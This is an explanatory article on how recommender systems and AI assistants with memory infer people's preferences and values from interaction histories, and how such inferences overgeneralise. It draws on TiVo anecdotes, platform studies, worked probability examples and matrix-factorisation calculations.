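# Inferring what people prefer and value from their interaction histories, and the risk of overgeneralising

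## What is being inferred, and what counts as overgeneralising

Preference inference means estimating what a person likes, wants or values from a record of what they have done. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each user of a service sees, do this continuously, as do AI assistants that keep notes about their users between conversations. Both work from an interaction history, which records what the system showed the person, what the person said or asked for, and how they responded. Both then use the result in situations that the history does not contain. Overgeneralisation is the error of applying such an inference to items, situations, times or levels of generality that the evidence does not support.

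The problem is older than current AI. In November 2002 Jeffrey Zaslow reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on people unhappy with what was recorded by their TiVo, a digital video recorder that taped the programmes its owner requested and, without being asked, others like them. Basil Iwanyk's recorder kept taping programmes with gay themes. Iwanyk, a film studio executive in Los Angeles, is straight, and he tried to correct it by recording war films. "I overcompensated," he told Zaslow, because the recorder then taped documentaries about Joseph Goebbels and Adolf Eichmann. David Cohen, a Philadelphia lawyer, gave a thumbs-down to every Korean programme his TiVo had picked for him, and the next day it taped the Chinese news. A TiVo could make its guesses from very few requests. In Time's *A TiVo into Your Soul*, a writer asks a new recorder for three programmes, and by the next morning it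 has taped four more, two of them in Spanish, which the writer does not speak.

TiVo's general manager told Zaslow that the box was merely "reacting to feedback you give it". Zaslow reports that the software searched several thousand programme details, such as actors and genres. It was the owners who concluded from its recordings that it took them for a certain sort of person. Their stories are anecdotes, chosen because they are funny, and they don't show how often the recorder guessed badly. The inference from programmes to person was wrong in one household but right in that of Dino Leon, a salon owner in Michigan. He said that his TiVo had quickly identified him and his partner as gay, and that it went on taping gay programmes when they tried to confuse it with Jerry Springer's talk show.

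### From exposure to value

Inferring what a person cares about from what appears on their screen means moving from exposure to action, then to signal, interest, preference, and value. The inference can fail at any of these steps.

Exposure is whatever the system showed the person. It limits everything that follows, since nobody can respond to a video that never appeared. The person then acts, for example by clicking, watching to the end, skipping or buying. Even the record of these actions can be wrong, because with music and television it is not always clear who in the household is listening or watching, if anyone is, as Jannach, Lerche and Zanker point out in their survey *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*. A television left on in an empty room, for instance, is logged as a watched programme.

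An action becomes an engagement signal when a system uses it as evidence of interest. Viewing time is a common but ambiguous example. According to Jannach and colleagues, a long stay on a page may mean that the reader is interested, finds the text hard to follow, or has been distracted.

An interest is a tendency to engage with a topic, whether or not the person is glad of it. Ray Everett-Church, another of Zaslow's interviewees, bought a baby book from Amazon for a pregnant friend, and the site recommended parenting books to him for weeks afterwards. The purchase was deliberate and was logged correctly, but it was evidence about his friend.

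A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given situation. A strong interest in an option does not show that the person prefers it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) note in *What are you optimizing for?* that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. Judged by hours watched, such a viewer has a strong interest in television, but they might still rank an evening with friends above another three episodes. Endorsement here means the person's agreement, on reflection, that an inferred interest, preference or value is really theirs.

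A value is a general priority that a person would cite as a reason for many different choices. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines values more broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Someone who always books the cheapest flight may value thrift, or may be short of money this year. The preference is the same either way, and we cannot tell from the bookings alone which value, if any, lies behind it.

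*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often such inferences fail in a working product. It describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook, which turns a person's recent activity into short phrases naming interests, such as "Reality TV", and displays a selection for the person to inspect and edit. When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the rejected entries, 41% reflected content that the user had viewed without personal interest and 29% reflected a transient interest. So in about 70% of rejections, the activity was real but the system drew the wrong conclusion from it. The 88.5% covers only the entries that Meta chose to display, after a filter had removed those with little supporting evidence, so the accuracy of everything the system inferred would probably be lower.

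### How a recommender and an assistant use the history

Large recommenders differ in detail, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe a common design. The system first gathers candidates: fast, rough filters cut a pool of possibly billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this person. It then scores each candidate. The score is typically a weighted sum of predicted responses, along these lines:

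score = w₁ × P(full watch) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + other terms

Each P is the estimated probability that this person will respond to this item in that way, and each w is a weight that reflects how much the service values that response. The other terms cover factors such as the source's credibility. As an invented example, suppose a full watch has a weight of 1, a share has a weight of 10, and nothing else counts. A video with a 60% chance of a full watch and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.7. One with chances of 30% and 5% scores 0.8, so it ranks higher. The system then ranks the candidates by score, often reorders them for variety, and logs how the person responds.

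That log feeds the next round of predictions, which creates a feedback loop in which the inference determines what the person sees and the person's responses update the inference. Every P in the sum is a forecast of an action. Choosing items by these forecasts assumes that behaviour is a good enough stand-in for what people want or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) notes that this assumption is imperfect.

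The probabilities come from other users' histories as well as the person's own. Most recommenders use patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that". A new user's first few responses match them with similar earlier users, and the system infers their other preferences from what those users did. It keeps its estimate of the person in a user profile, usually a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. CLEAR adds a layer of readable phrases on top of the numbers.

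An assistant with memory stores its profile of the user as sentences. During or after a conversation it writes a note, for instance that the user drinks tea and avoids coffee. When the user makes a later request, the software finds the stored notes closest to it in meaning and adds them to the text that the language model reads before answering. In one example prompt from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the model receives the 20 memories most similar to the request, along with an instruction to use those that are clearly relevant and not to force in the others. A more aggressive version instructs the model always to look for connections with the user's background and habits, and to tailor the examples and framing even of factual answers. The same note can therefore have a narrow or a very wide effect, depending on how the developer words the prompt.

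Selecting memories by similarity can also go wrong, because a memory may be close in meaning to the request but wrong for the occasion, as *Beyond Similarity* (2026) observes of personal AI agents. For example, "drinks tea" closely matches a question about what to serve at four o'clock, even if the guests prefer something else.

### Four kinds of overgeneralisation

An inference can reach too far in four directions.

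1. Across items. A person watches one video about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the system fills the feed with mental health content of every sort. The difficulty is that any item has many features, and a single choice does not reveal which of them mattered. A. J. Meyer, a web developer in Zaslow's article, ordered a documentary about New York from Amazon. The site then offered him countless documentaries, including one on the history of the thimble. He may have cared about New York and not at all about documentaries. Cohen's trouble with the Chinese news was the reverse: his thumbs-down covered Korean programmes and did not extend to the neighbouring case he also wanted gone.

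2. Across situations. A person drinks tea at home, and the assistant suggests tea for a guest. Here the preference is true and remains true, but it has no bearing on the present request. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built a test called *PairPref* around such cases. In one of them, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with enough credit for the self-serve urn and nothing better. Claude Opus 5, a model from the company Anthropic, advised the user to skip the urn and put off coffee until they could visit another shop. A cruder slip appears in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), where a request for a gift for a cat drew a party-like answer because of the user's remembered taste for lively reunions.

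3. Across time. The system treats a passing interest as a lasting one. Someone who spends two months choosing a wedding venue has, for those two months, a strong and genuine interest in venues, and after the wedding has none. The 29% of rejections in CLEAR that users put down to transient interests belong here. An error of this kind is hard to see at the moment of inference, because the evidence for a phase and the evidence for a lifelong hobby can look identical in the first weeks.

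4. Across levels. The system reads a viewing habit as a value: a run of true-crime series becomes a belief in harsh punishment. Iwanyk joked that his recorder had taken him for someone reminiscing about the Third Reich, which is a jump of this sort, from a taste in programmes to a political sympathy. The stakes are higher than with the other three. A mistaken interest in war films fills a disk with unwanted recordings. A mistaken value can affect advice on matters far from television, since a value is by definition a reason for many different choices.

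An inference may be sound in one of these directions and unsound in another. The tea drinker may have liked every brand for thirty years, but that is no evidence of what the guest prefers. An inference can also fail in more than one direction at once, as when Amazon generalised from the purchase of one baby book to a whole category and continued to do so for weeks.

### How far the evidence reaches

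A system has to generalise to be useful. A recommender that inferred nothing beyond the items in the history could only offer those items again. Much of a recommender's usefulness comes from showing people things they could not have asked for. As Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out, nobody can search for a news event they have not heard of. Similarly, an assistant's note that a user is vegetarian would be nearly worthless if it applied only to the dish under discussion when the user mentioned it.

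An inference should be supported by evidence, and *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) offers a way to grade how well it is. The researchers gave 12 language models three facts about an invented person and asked for personalised writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. The facts left out about 12 of the person's 15 attributes, so any personalised answer had to go beyond them. The researchers then sorted the claims in each answer by their distance from the evidence. Grounded claims restate a fact, reasonable claims extend one by a single common-sense step, stereotyped claims fill the gap with what is usual for an occupation or group, and fabricated claims have no basis.

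Stereotyped and fabricated claims together made up between 35% and 49% of each model's output. This is partly due to the tasks, since nobody can describe an unseen apartment from three facts without making things up, and everyday requests might well produce less invention. The grading method is useful beyond these tasks because it assesses whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. If a model writes that a software engineer lives in a minimalist apartment, the claim counts as unsupported even if the engineer does live in one. By that standard, the programmes TiVo chose for Dino Leon may have rested on no better evidence than the ones it chose for Iwanyk, even though Leon welcomed them.

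How much evidence to require for an inferred interest is partly a design choice, and CLEAR gives figures for the trade-offs. Before displaying an inferred interest, the system searches the person's history for events that support it. Guo and colleagues varied the minimum number of supporting events and compared the resulting profiles with a reference profile written by a language model.

| Minimum supporting events | Retained interests that match the reference | Reference interests retained |
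|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| One | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| Three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Meta settled on a minimum of three. Compared with having no minimum, this raised precision by 7.5 percentage points but lost more than a third of the reference interests the system would otherwise have kept. The reference interests came from a model, not from users, so the figures show the general trade-off more reliably than its exact size.

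A stricter count reduces the risk of inferring an interest from a single stray view. But it does little to prevent a wrong inference about someone who watched three cookery programmes because a flatmate had the remote control, and it doesn't show who the tea is for.

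## Deciding what each action is evidence of

Meta's minimum of three supporting events helps only if each event is a sign of interest. Before a system counts actions, its builders have to decide what each one is evidence of and how strong that evidence is.

### Predicting behaviour in the hope of learning a preference

Recommenders predict what people will do, but their builders usually hope to learn what people want. Kleinberg et al. (2023) named this mismatch in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not measure, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour.

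Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that monitors what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen accordingly. The manufacturer's only aim is to make a pantry that people will be glad to own. The pantry always keeps milk in stock, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to limit them by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always get eaten, so it replaces the small bags with large ones, and then orders more large ones. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

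The pantry correctly forecast what its owner would eat. The mistake was treating those forecasts as evidence of what the owner wanted in the kitchen. Another year of data would not have exposed this mistake, because it would have improved the forecasts without showing whether the owner was glad.

The paper compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine crew can turn an echo time into a distance because physicists know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring preferences from clicks requires similar knowledge of how preferences produce clicks, and some of it exists. Eye-tracking studies helped measure how much more often people click search results near the top of the page, even when better ones are lower down, and search engineers improved their rankings by allowing for this bias. But psychologists have mostly established the direction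 of such effects, not their size. They know, for example, that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, but designing a ranking system requires knowing how much more.

### When more engagement means a worse match

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, had already turned the pantry owner's trouble into a mathematical model. The model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two selves. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other is deliberate, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

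- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self. When it does, the person goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this property of the content its moreishness.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants to see more.
- v is the average value that the deliberate self gets from an item while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time that one item takes.

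A session has two phases. While the deliberate self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item yields a net value of v − W. Once that interest has gone, the person keeps scrolling for as long as one item after another grips the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

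average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and never opens the app. Otherwise, raising either p or q makes the session longer, but raising p leaves the person worse off and raising q leaves them better off. The table shows this for invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value to the person |
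|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

If a platform records only session length, its data show 20 items for the interesting content and 19 for the moreish content, which gives it little reason to think that the interesting content suits the person and the moreish content hardly does. The last row corresponds to something people do in practice. If a platform makes its content steadily more moreish, sessions lengthen until the person quits without any warning in the data.

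Moreishness is not always harmful, because content that grips people is often better too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, and q stays at 0.90. The person's net value then peaks when p is about 0.68 and a session runs to about 12 items. The longest sessions, of about 30 items, come when p is about 0.95, and by then net value has fallen to zero. Extra engagement therefore indicates a better match up to about 12 items and a worse one beyond that.

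These results are theoretical, and they depend on counting the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification could reject that assumption. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, so the problem they describe follows from reading behaviour as preference, even without greed.

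### How far one action should move an estimate

A single action can be weak evidence of an interest even when nobody is acting on impulse, because people without the interest do the same thing. Suppose 5% of users have a lasting interest in some topic. When shown a video on it, interested users watch with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. If 1,000 users are shown the video, about 40 of the 50 interested users will watch, and so will about 190 of the other 950. So only about 40 of the 230 who watch are interested, and seeing a user watch the video raises the probability that they are interested from 5% to about 17%.

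The same calculation is quicker in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and each watch multiplies them by 4 (0.8/0.2). After one watch they are 4 to 19, after two they are 16 to 19 (46%), and after three they are 64 to 19 (77%).

Multiplying by four each time is correct only if the watches are independent, meaning that, among people with the same level of interest, one watch does not make the next more likely. Suppose instead that the person started a video one idle evening and put the phone down, and autoplay ran two more on the same topic. Those two would have played whether or not the person was interested, so each multiplies the odds by 1. The estimate should stay near 17%, but a system that multiplies by four for all three watches reports 77%.

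Treating linked actions as independent is a main source of false confidence in inferred interests. It also weakens the three-event minimum, since all three events can come from one evening. Most real cases fall between full independence and a single cause. A builder who cannot tell how closely the actions are linked can at least count evenings instead of videos, or give less weight to later actions in the same session.

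A missing action is usually weaker evidence still. If the person saw the video offered and skipped it, the odds fall by a factor of four and the estimate drops from 5% to about 1.3%. But most people are never shown most videos. If the app shows this video to one user in a hundred, regardless of interest, the fact that someone has not watched it lowers the estimate only from 5% to 4.97%. To distinguish a skipped video from one that was never shown, a system has to log what it showed as well as what people watched.

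An early and influential answer came from Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, who were working with television viewing records. They kept a guess about whether a viewer likes a programme separate from their confidence in that guess. Let r be the amount watched, so that r is 1 for one complete viewing, 0.7 for 70% of the programme, and 0 for none of it. Then:

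guess = 1 if r is above 0, and 0 if r is 0

confidence = 1 + αr

They found that setting α to 40 worked well. A programme that the viewer has seen once gets a guess of 1 with a confidence of 41, and a programme that they have never watched gets a guess of 0 with a confidence of 1. The method then looks for a list of numbers for each viewer and each programme, such that combining the two lists gives a prediction close to the guess. It does this by making the following sum, taken over every pair of viewer and programme, as small as possible:

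sum of confidence × (guess − prediction)² + a penalty for large numbers in the lists

An error on the watched programme counts 41 times as much as an equal error on the unwatched one. The method can therefore predict that a viewer will like something they have never watched, with only a small penalty for contradicting the guess of 0.

Hu and colleagues also dealt with a version of the idle evening. Viewers often leave the television on the same channel when a programme ends, so the researchers gave less weight to the programmes that followed. The third programme after a change of channel counted for half, and the fifth for almost nothing. But the formula doesn't correct the mistake in the pantry example. The confidence it assigns to a preference rises with consumption, so it would assign extremely high confidence to a preference for Doritos.

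### Engagement set against what people say they want

To find out how far people's behaviour diverges from their preferences in practice, researchers have to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The ranking predicted engagement such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

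Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones that Twitter's engagement ranking picked to those from a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the ranking picked were also considerably angrier. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

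Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people prefer. Ranking by it did slightly better overall than no ranking, though the improvement was small for so much data. It was most misleading on a subject where people react strongly to things they would rather not see. The study covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

A later study of the same platform, by then called X, suggests that following an account is better evidence of a person's values than the actions that the feed's ranking relies on. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared the labels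 with the values that users said they held. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking amplified from among those same posts had a slight negative correlation with users' stated values, at −0.15. A replication found the same negative pattern for Democrats but a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

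Epstein and colleagues found that people tended to like and repost posts that fitted their stated values, but replies did not follow this pattern. For Democrats the correlation was 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies, and for Republicans it was 0.28 and 0.06. People often reply in order to argue. Yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may bring the person more posts of the same kind. The researchers note that nobody has tested this mechanism causally, and their data on individual actions are limited to 961 actions from 149 people.

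To interpret an action, a builder needs to know both how much thought went into it and whether it was favourable. *The Inversion Problem* suggests comparing quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as commenting, because slower actions tend to be more deliberate and so closer to what people want. That may be true in general, but a deliberate reply can still express dislike.

### Hurried choices as training data

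In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) used people's tendency to favour their own group to test whether quick choices make worse training data. In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from recommendations by strangers whose names signalled race and gender. The researchers had assigned the names to the films at random. They told some participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting in milliseconds, and told the others that they had plenty of time, 15 minutes.

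Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when someone from their own group recommended it. For rushed participants, the gap was 3.1 points. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than others, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one position higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The participants showed no statistically significant preference for their own group in either condition, and the small preference they did show was larger among the unhurried (0.8 points against 0.5). Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices favoured the men's own group by 3.3 positions, and the one trained on unhurried choices by 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can turn a slight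 tendency into a clear difference in rank. This is plausible, and it means that a trained system may be biased even when a check of the raw data finds no bias. But the experiment is weaker evidence that hurry was the cause, since the rushed choices were no more biased than the unhurried ones.

The researchers also studied Facebook by having 662 users in the United States share their screens with an interviewer and rate how much they wanted to see each post by a person among the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Posts from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 positions higher than equally wanted posts from other friends. The difference was 1.11 positions among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims. Users' own ratings barely favoured either group, so the ranking reflected a preference that users did not report.

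Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias of this kind in either country. In a separate survey, users said they put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post, which fits the theory. But the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison cannot show that hurry is the reason for the difference in bias.

### Actions aimed at the system

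Some people act to influence the system, although everything so far assumes that they respond only to the item in front of them. Basil Iwanyk, for example, recorded war films to change what his TiVo taped. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how common this is. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions, and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose every song at random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

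In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told a third nothing new. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

To check whether participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, Cen and colleagues had also told half of them at the outset that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Those expecting recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that they were acting with their future recommendations in mind. Paid volunteers in a ten-minute study may still be more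 attentive than someone with music on in the kitchen. But in a survey afterwards, nearly half said they deliberately try to influence what the services they use in ordinary life recommend. Some keep several accounts for different moods, and some ignore songs they like to avoid getting too many similar ones.

If a like is partly an instruction to a particular algorithm, a missing like may also mean that the person saw the song, enjoyed it, and held back on purpose. Likes collected under one algorithm may then be a poor guide to behaviour under the next, even when the person's taste in music has not changed.

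Steering does not necessarily make inference worse. Someone who presses "like" more often because likes affect future recommendations is supplying more evidence, and usually wants the system to get their taste right. But the platform records only the action, so it is hard to separate how much the person likes the song from how much they want to influence next week's playlist.

### What each signal costs

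A builder has to choose which signals to use and how heavily to weight them. The plentiful ones tend to be the ambiguous ones.

| Signal | Volume | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Very high | Often automatic, and position on the page affects them |
| Watch time | Very high | Depends on the video's length, and passive watching resembles enjoyment |
| Likes | Low | Some people like freely and others hardly ever, and some use likes to steer |
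| Replies | Low | May express disagreement |
| Survey answers | Very low | Only some people respond, and they may not say what they really want |

One approach is to use every type of response and try to separate what each one measures. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, which Google tested on YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos. For each viewer and video, one part of the system predicts the responses from three things that are weak evidence of whether the video suits the person: its length, how readily this viewer gives responses of that type, and the circumstances of the session. Another part explains whatever is left over. In effect, a like counts for less if the viewer likes everything than if they rarely like anything.

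The leftover part consists of three numbers that represent how much the person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is favourable. The ranking score uses the first and third. It leaves out how actively the person responds, because that is evidence of preference only if one knows whether the response is favourable. Replies on X pose the same difficulty. During training, the system also ignores missing likes and survey answers where it has no valid observation, instead of counting them as dislike.

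The new system was better than the old one at predicting likes and dislikes. It was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video, mainly because it did worse on videos under a minute. Chang and colleagues think the old system had been exploiting people's tendency to finish these short videos anyway. In a 14-day trial on live traffic, the new system raised what the company calls its primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%. The paper does not define that metric, so it's hard to know how closely the gain reflects what viewers would endorse. The system also learns mostly from behaviour, so it cannot recover a motive that leaves no trace in any of its signals.

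Platforms have good reasons not to rely on surveys alone. They collect clicks and watch time from every user all day, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do are not a random sample. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because what people say may not predict what they do and partly because people may give the answer they think the questioner wants.

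Their own study shows another drawback. When they reordered each participant's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People had asked for less of what they disagreed with, and some might not endorse the feed if they saw what was missing from it.

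Platforms also have a financial reason to prefer engagement, since most sell advertising and earn more when people stay longer. Even so, many train models to predict survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, according to 18 experts from seven large platforms at a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues. The experts also agreed that this can improve the rate at which users come back.

*The Inversion Problem* recommends the same technique of surveying a small sample, learning how behaviour relates to what people say they want, and applying that relationship to everyone else. If 50-year-old pantry owners say they regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, and 18-year-old athletes say they mostly don't, the pantry can restock differently for each group without asking every customer. But a 50-year-old who has no regrets about Doritos then gets small bags because of what other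 50-year-olds said.

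## Turning a few signals into a broad profile

A recommender has to use a person's responses to a handful of videos to score thousands that the person has never seen. It fills the gaps in its data about that person with data about other people.

### Users and items as points

Hu and colleagues' method for television gave each viewer and each programme a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point on a map with one axis for each number. To score a programme for a viewer, the system takes the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding up the results. Real models have many axes. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) used 50 to place about 140,000 viewers and 21,000 films. Two are enough to show how the method works and where it can infer too much.

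Suppose the first axis relates to studying and the second to painful personal experience. A video of study tips sits at (1, 0), a trauma diary at (0, 1) and an explainer about ADHD at (1, 1). In a real system, nobody names the axes. Training finds positions that reproduce who watched what, so the explainer would end up at (1, 1) if it appealed both to people who watch study tips and to people who watch trauma diaries.

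A new user now watches the explainer. Count a watch as 1 and a skip as 0, and write the user's unknown position as (a, b). The explainer's score is then a + b, and the system looks for the position that makes this sum as small as possible:

(1 − a − b)² + a² + b²

The first term is the error in predicting the watch. The other two penalise the squared length of the user's vector, which keeps the numbers small when there is little data. The minimum is at a = b = 1/3, so the diary and the study tips both score 0.33. If the user then skips the diary, the sum gains the term (0 − b)², and the minimum moves to a = 0.4, b = 0.2.

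| Video | Position | Score after watching the explainer | Score after also skipping the diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD explainer | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Trauma diary | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Study tips | (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The model starts to overgeneralise at the first watch, which is evidence only about the sum a + b. Someone at (1, 0), who cares about studying and not at all about trauma, would have watched the explainer, and so would someone at (0, 1), with the opposite tastes. Without the penalty, both positions fit the data perfectly. The penalty selects the shortest vector, which splits the credit equally between the two axes, so the diary's score of 0.33 comes from a rule for breaking ties. A football video at (0, 0) scores zero. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so even this small difference, produced by one explainer, puts a stranger's trauma diary above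 the football video.

The skip corrects this only in part. The diary still scores 0.2 because the watched explainer still raises b. The score falls to 0.08 after five skips of similar diaries, but it never reaches zero. The first skip also raises the score of the study tips from 0.33 to 0.40, although the user has done nothing with study tips. That is a sensible guess if one of the two axes must explain the first watch. But the user may have watched because a nephew had just received a diagnosis, a reason that neither axis represents.

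The same calculation can show how little the system has learned. The penalty amounts to assuming at the start that each of the user's numbers is 0, give or take 1. If the noise in a single response is also about 1, one watch moves the diary's score from 0 to 0.33 and reduces its standard deviation only from 1 to 0.82. A system that stores only the 0.33 has no record of that remaining uncertainty.

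### Borrowing from people who look similar

In the example, other users shaped the map but did not directly affect the new user's position on it. The penalty pulled that position towards (0, 0), which represents no interest in anything. A designer can instead make the penalty pull towards the average position of similar users, so that a newcomer starts with a plausible set of tastes.

Suppose the average position of people who begin with the ADHD explainer is (0.2, 0.8), because most of them go on to watch trauma diaries. A new user who starts at that average stays there, since it already predicts perfectly that they watch the explainer. The diary then scores 0.8 instead of 0.33, even though the user has done exactly what they did before. One skip now lowers the diary's score to 0.48, and five skips are needed to bring it below 0.2, roughly where a single skip left it without the borrowed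 average.

Whether data from similar users helps to predict a person's preferences depends on how much those users differ from one another. Consider two hypothetical groups whose members watch, on average, half of the diaries they see. In the first group, everyone watches about half. In the second, half the members watch 90% and the rest watch 10%. If a new member of the first group skips two diaries, the best estimate of the chance that they will watch the next one is still about 50%, because people who watch half of what they see often skip two in a row. In the second group, the same two skips lower the estimate to 11%, because the new member is almost certainly one of those who watch few diaries. A system that stores only the group's average cannot distinguish these cases. Even before the first skip, an estimate of 50% doesn't match the viewing rate of anyone in the second group.

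Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Child as Econometrician* that any learner with little data can reasonably make some use of other people's preferences to infer one person's. They compared two hypotheses that a small child might hold, one that everyone likes the same things and the other that each person has their own tastes. After a few observations, the first does better because it explains nearly as much with fewer assumptions. As observations accumulate, small but consistent differences between people make the second the better explanation.

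Lucas and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, in which toddlers saw an adult enjoy raw broccoli and show disgust at crackers. The toddlers preferred the crackers. When the adult asked for some food, only one in eight of the 14-month-olds offered broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds. The younger children's assumption that everyone likes crackers fit their experience so far, but it was wrong about this adult, who had just shown disgust at them.

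Inferring a person's preferences from a group's average becomes stereotyping at about the point where the average outweighs what the person has shown. It is also stereotyping when the group's shared trait, such as age or occupation, has little to do with the taste in question. A sensible design gives the group less weight as the person's own responses come in, and reduces that weight faster where members of the group disagree.

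### How broadly to read three cat videos

A profile can become broad through data from similar users or through the category chosen to describe a person's interests. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 animal videos, 10 of them about cats, and a person has watched three videos, all about cats. Both "likes cats" and the broader "likes animals" fit this history.

If each watched video is a random draw from whatever the person likes, someone who likes animals in general would probably have watched a dog video by now, so three cat videos in a row suggest a narrower liking for cats. A person who likes cats would draw any particular cat video with probability 1/10, and any particular three in a row with probability 1/1,000. For a person who likes all animals, those probabilities are 1/100 and 1/1,000,000. The three videos therefore support the narrow reading 1,000 times more strongly. Psychologists call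 this the size principle. When two categories both fit the examples, each new example favours the smaller one, here by a factor of 10. Even if animal lovers were assumed to be 20 times as common as people who like only cats, the odds after three videos would be 50 to 1 in favour of cats.

But the argument fails if the platform chose to show only cats. Someone who likes all animals would then have watched the same three videos, so the data fit both readings equally well. Even three hundred videos from that feed would not show whether the viewer also likes dogs.

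Most feeds lie somewhere between these extremes. The table assumes that an animal lover is equally likely to watch any animal video on offer.

| Share of cats among the animal videos shown | Chance that an animal lover's three watches are all cats | Support for "likes cats" over "likes animals" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 18% | 0.6% | 171 to 1 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 to 1 |
| 90% | 73% | 1.4 to 1 |
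| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The person behaves the same way in every row. A system that assumes the first row applies when the last one does will be almost certain, without evidence, that the person has no particular wish for dogs. This inference is too narrow, but like many that are too broad, it comes from treating the platform's choices as the person's.

Small children avoid this mistake. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) had three- and four-year-olds watch a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. Red discs made up 100%, 50% or 18% of the box, depending on the group. The experimenter then set out a red disc and two other toys and asked which one Squirrel liked. Each child answered twice, with different toys the second time. On average, children picked the toy the puppet had taken 0.96 times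 out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%.

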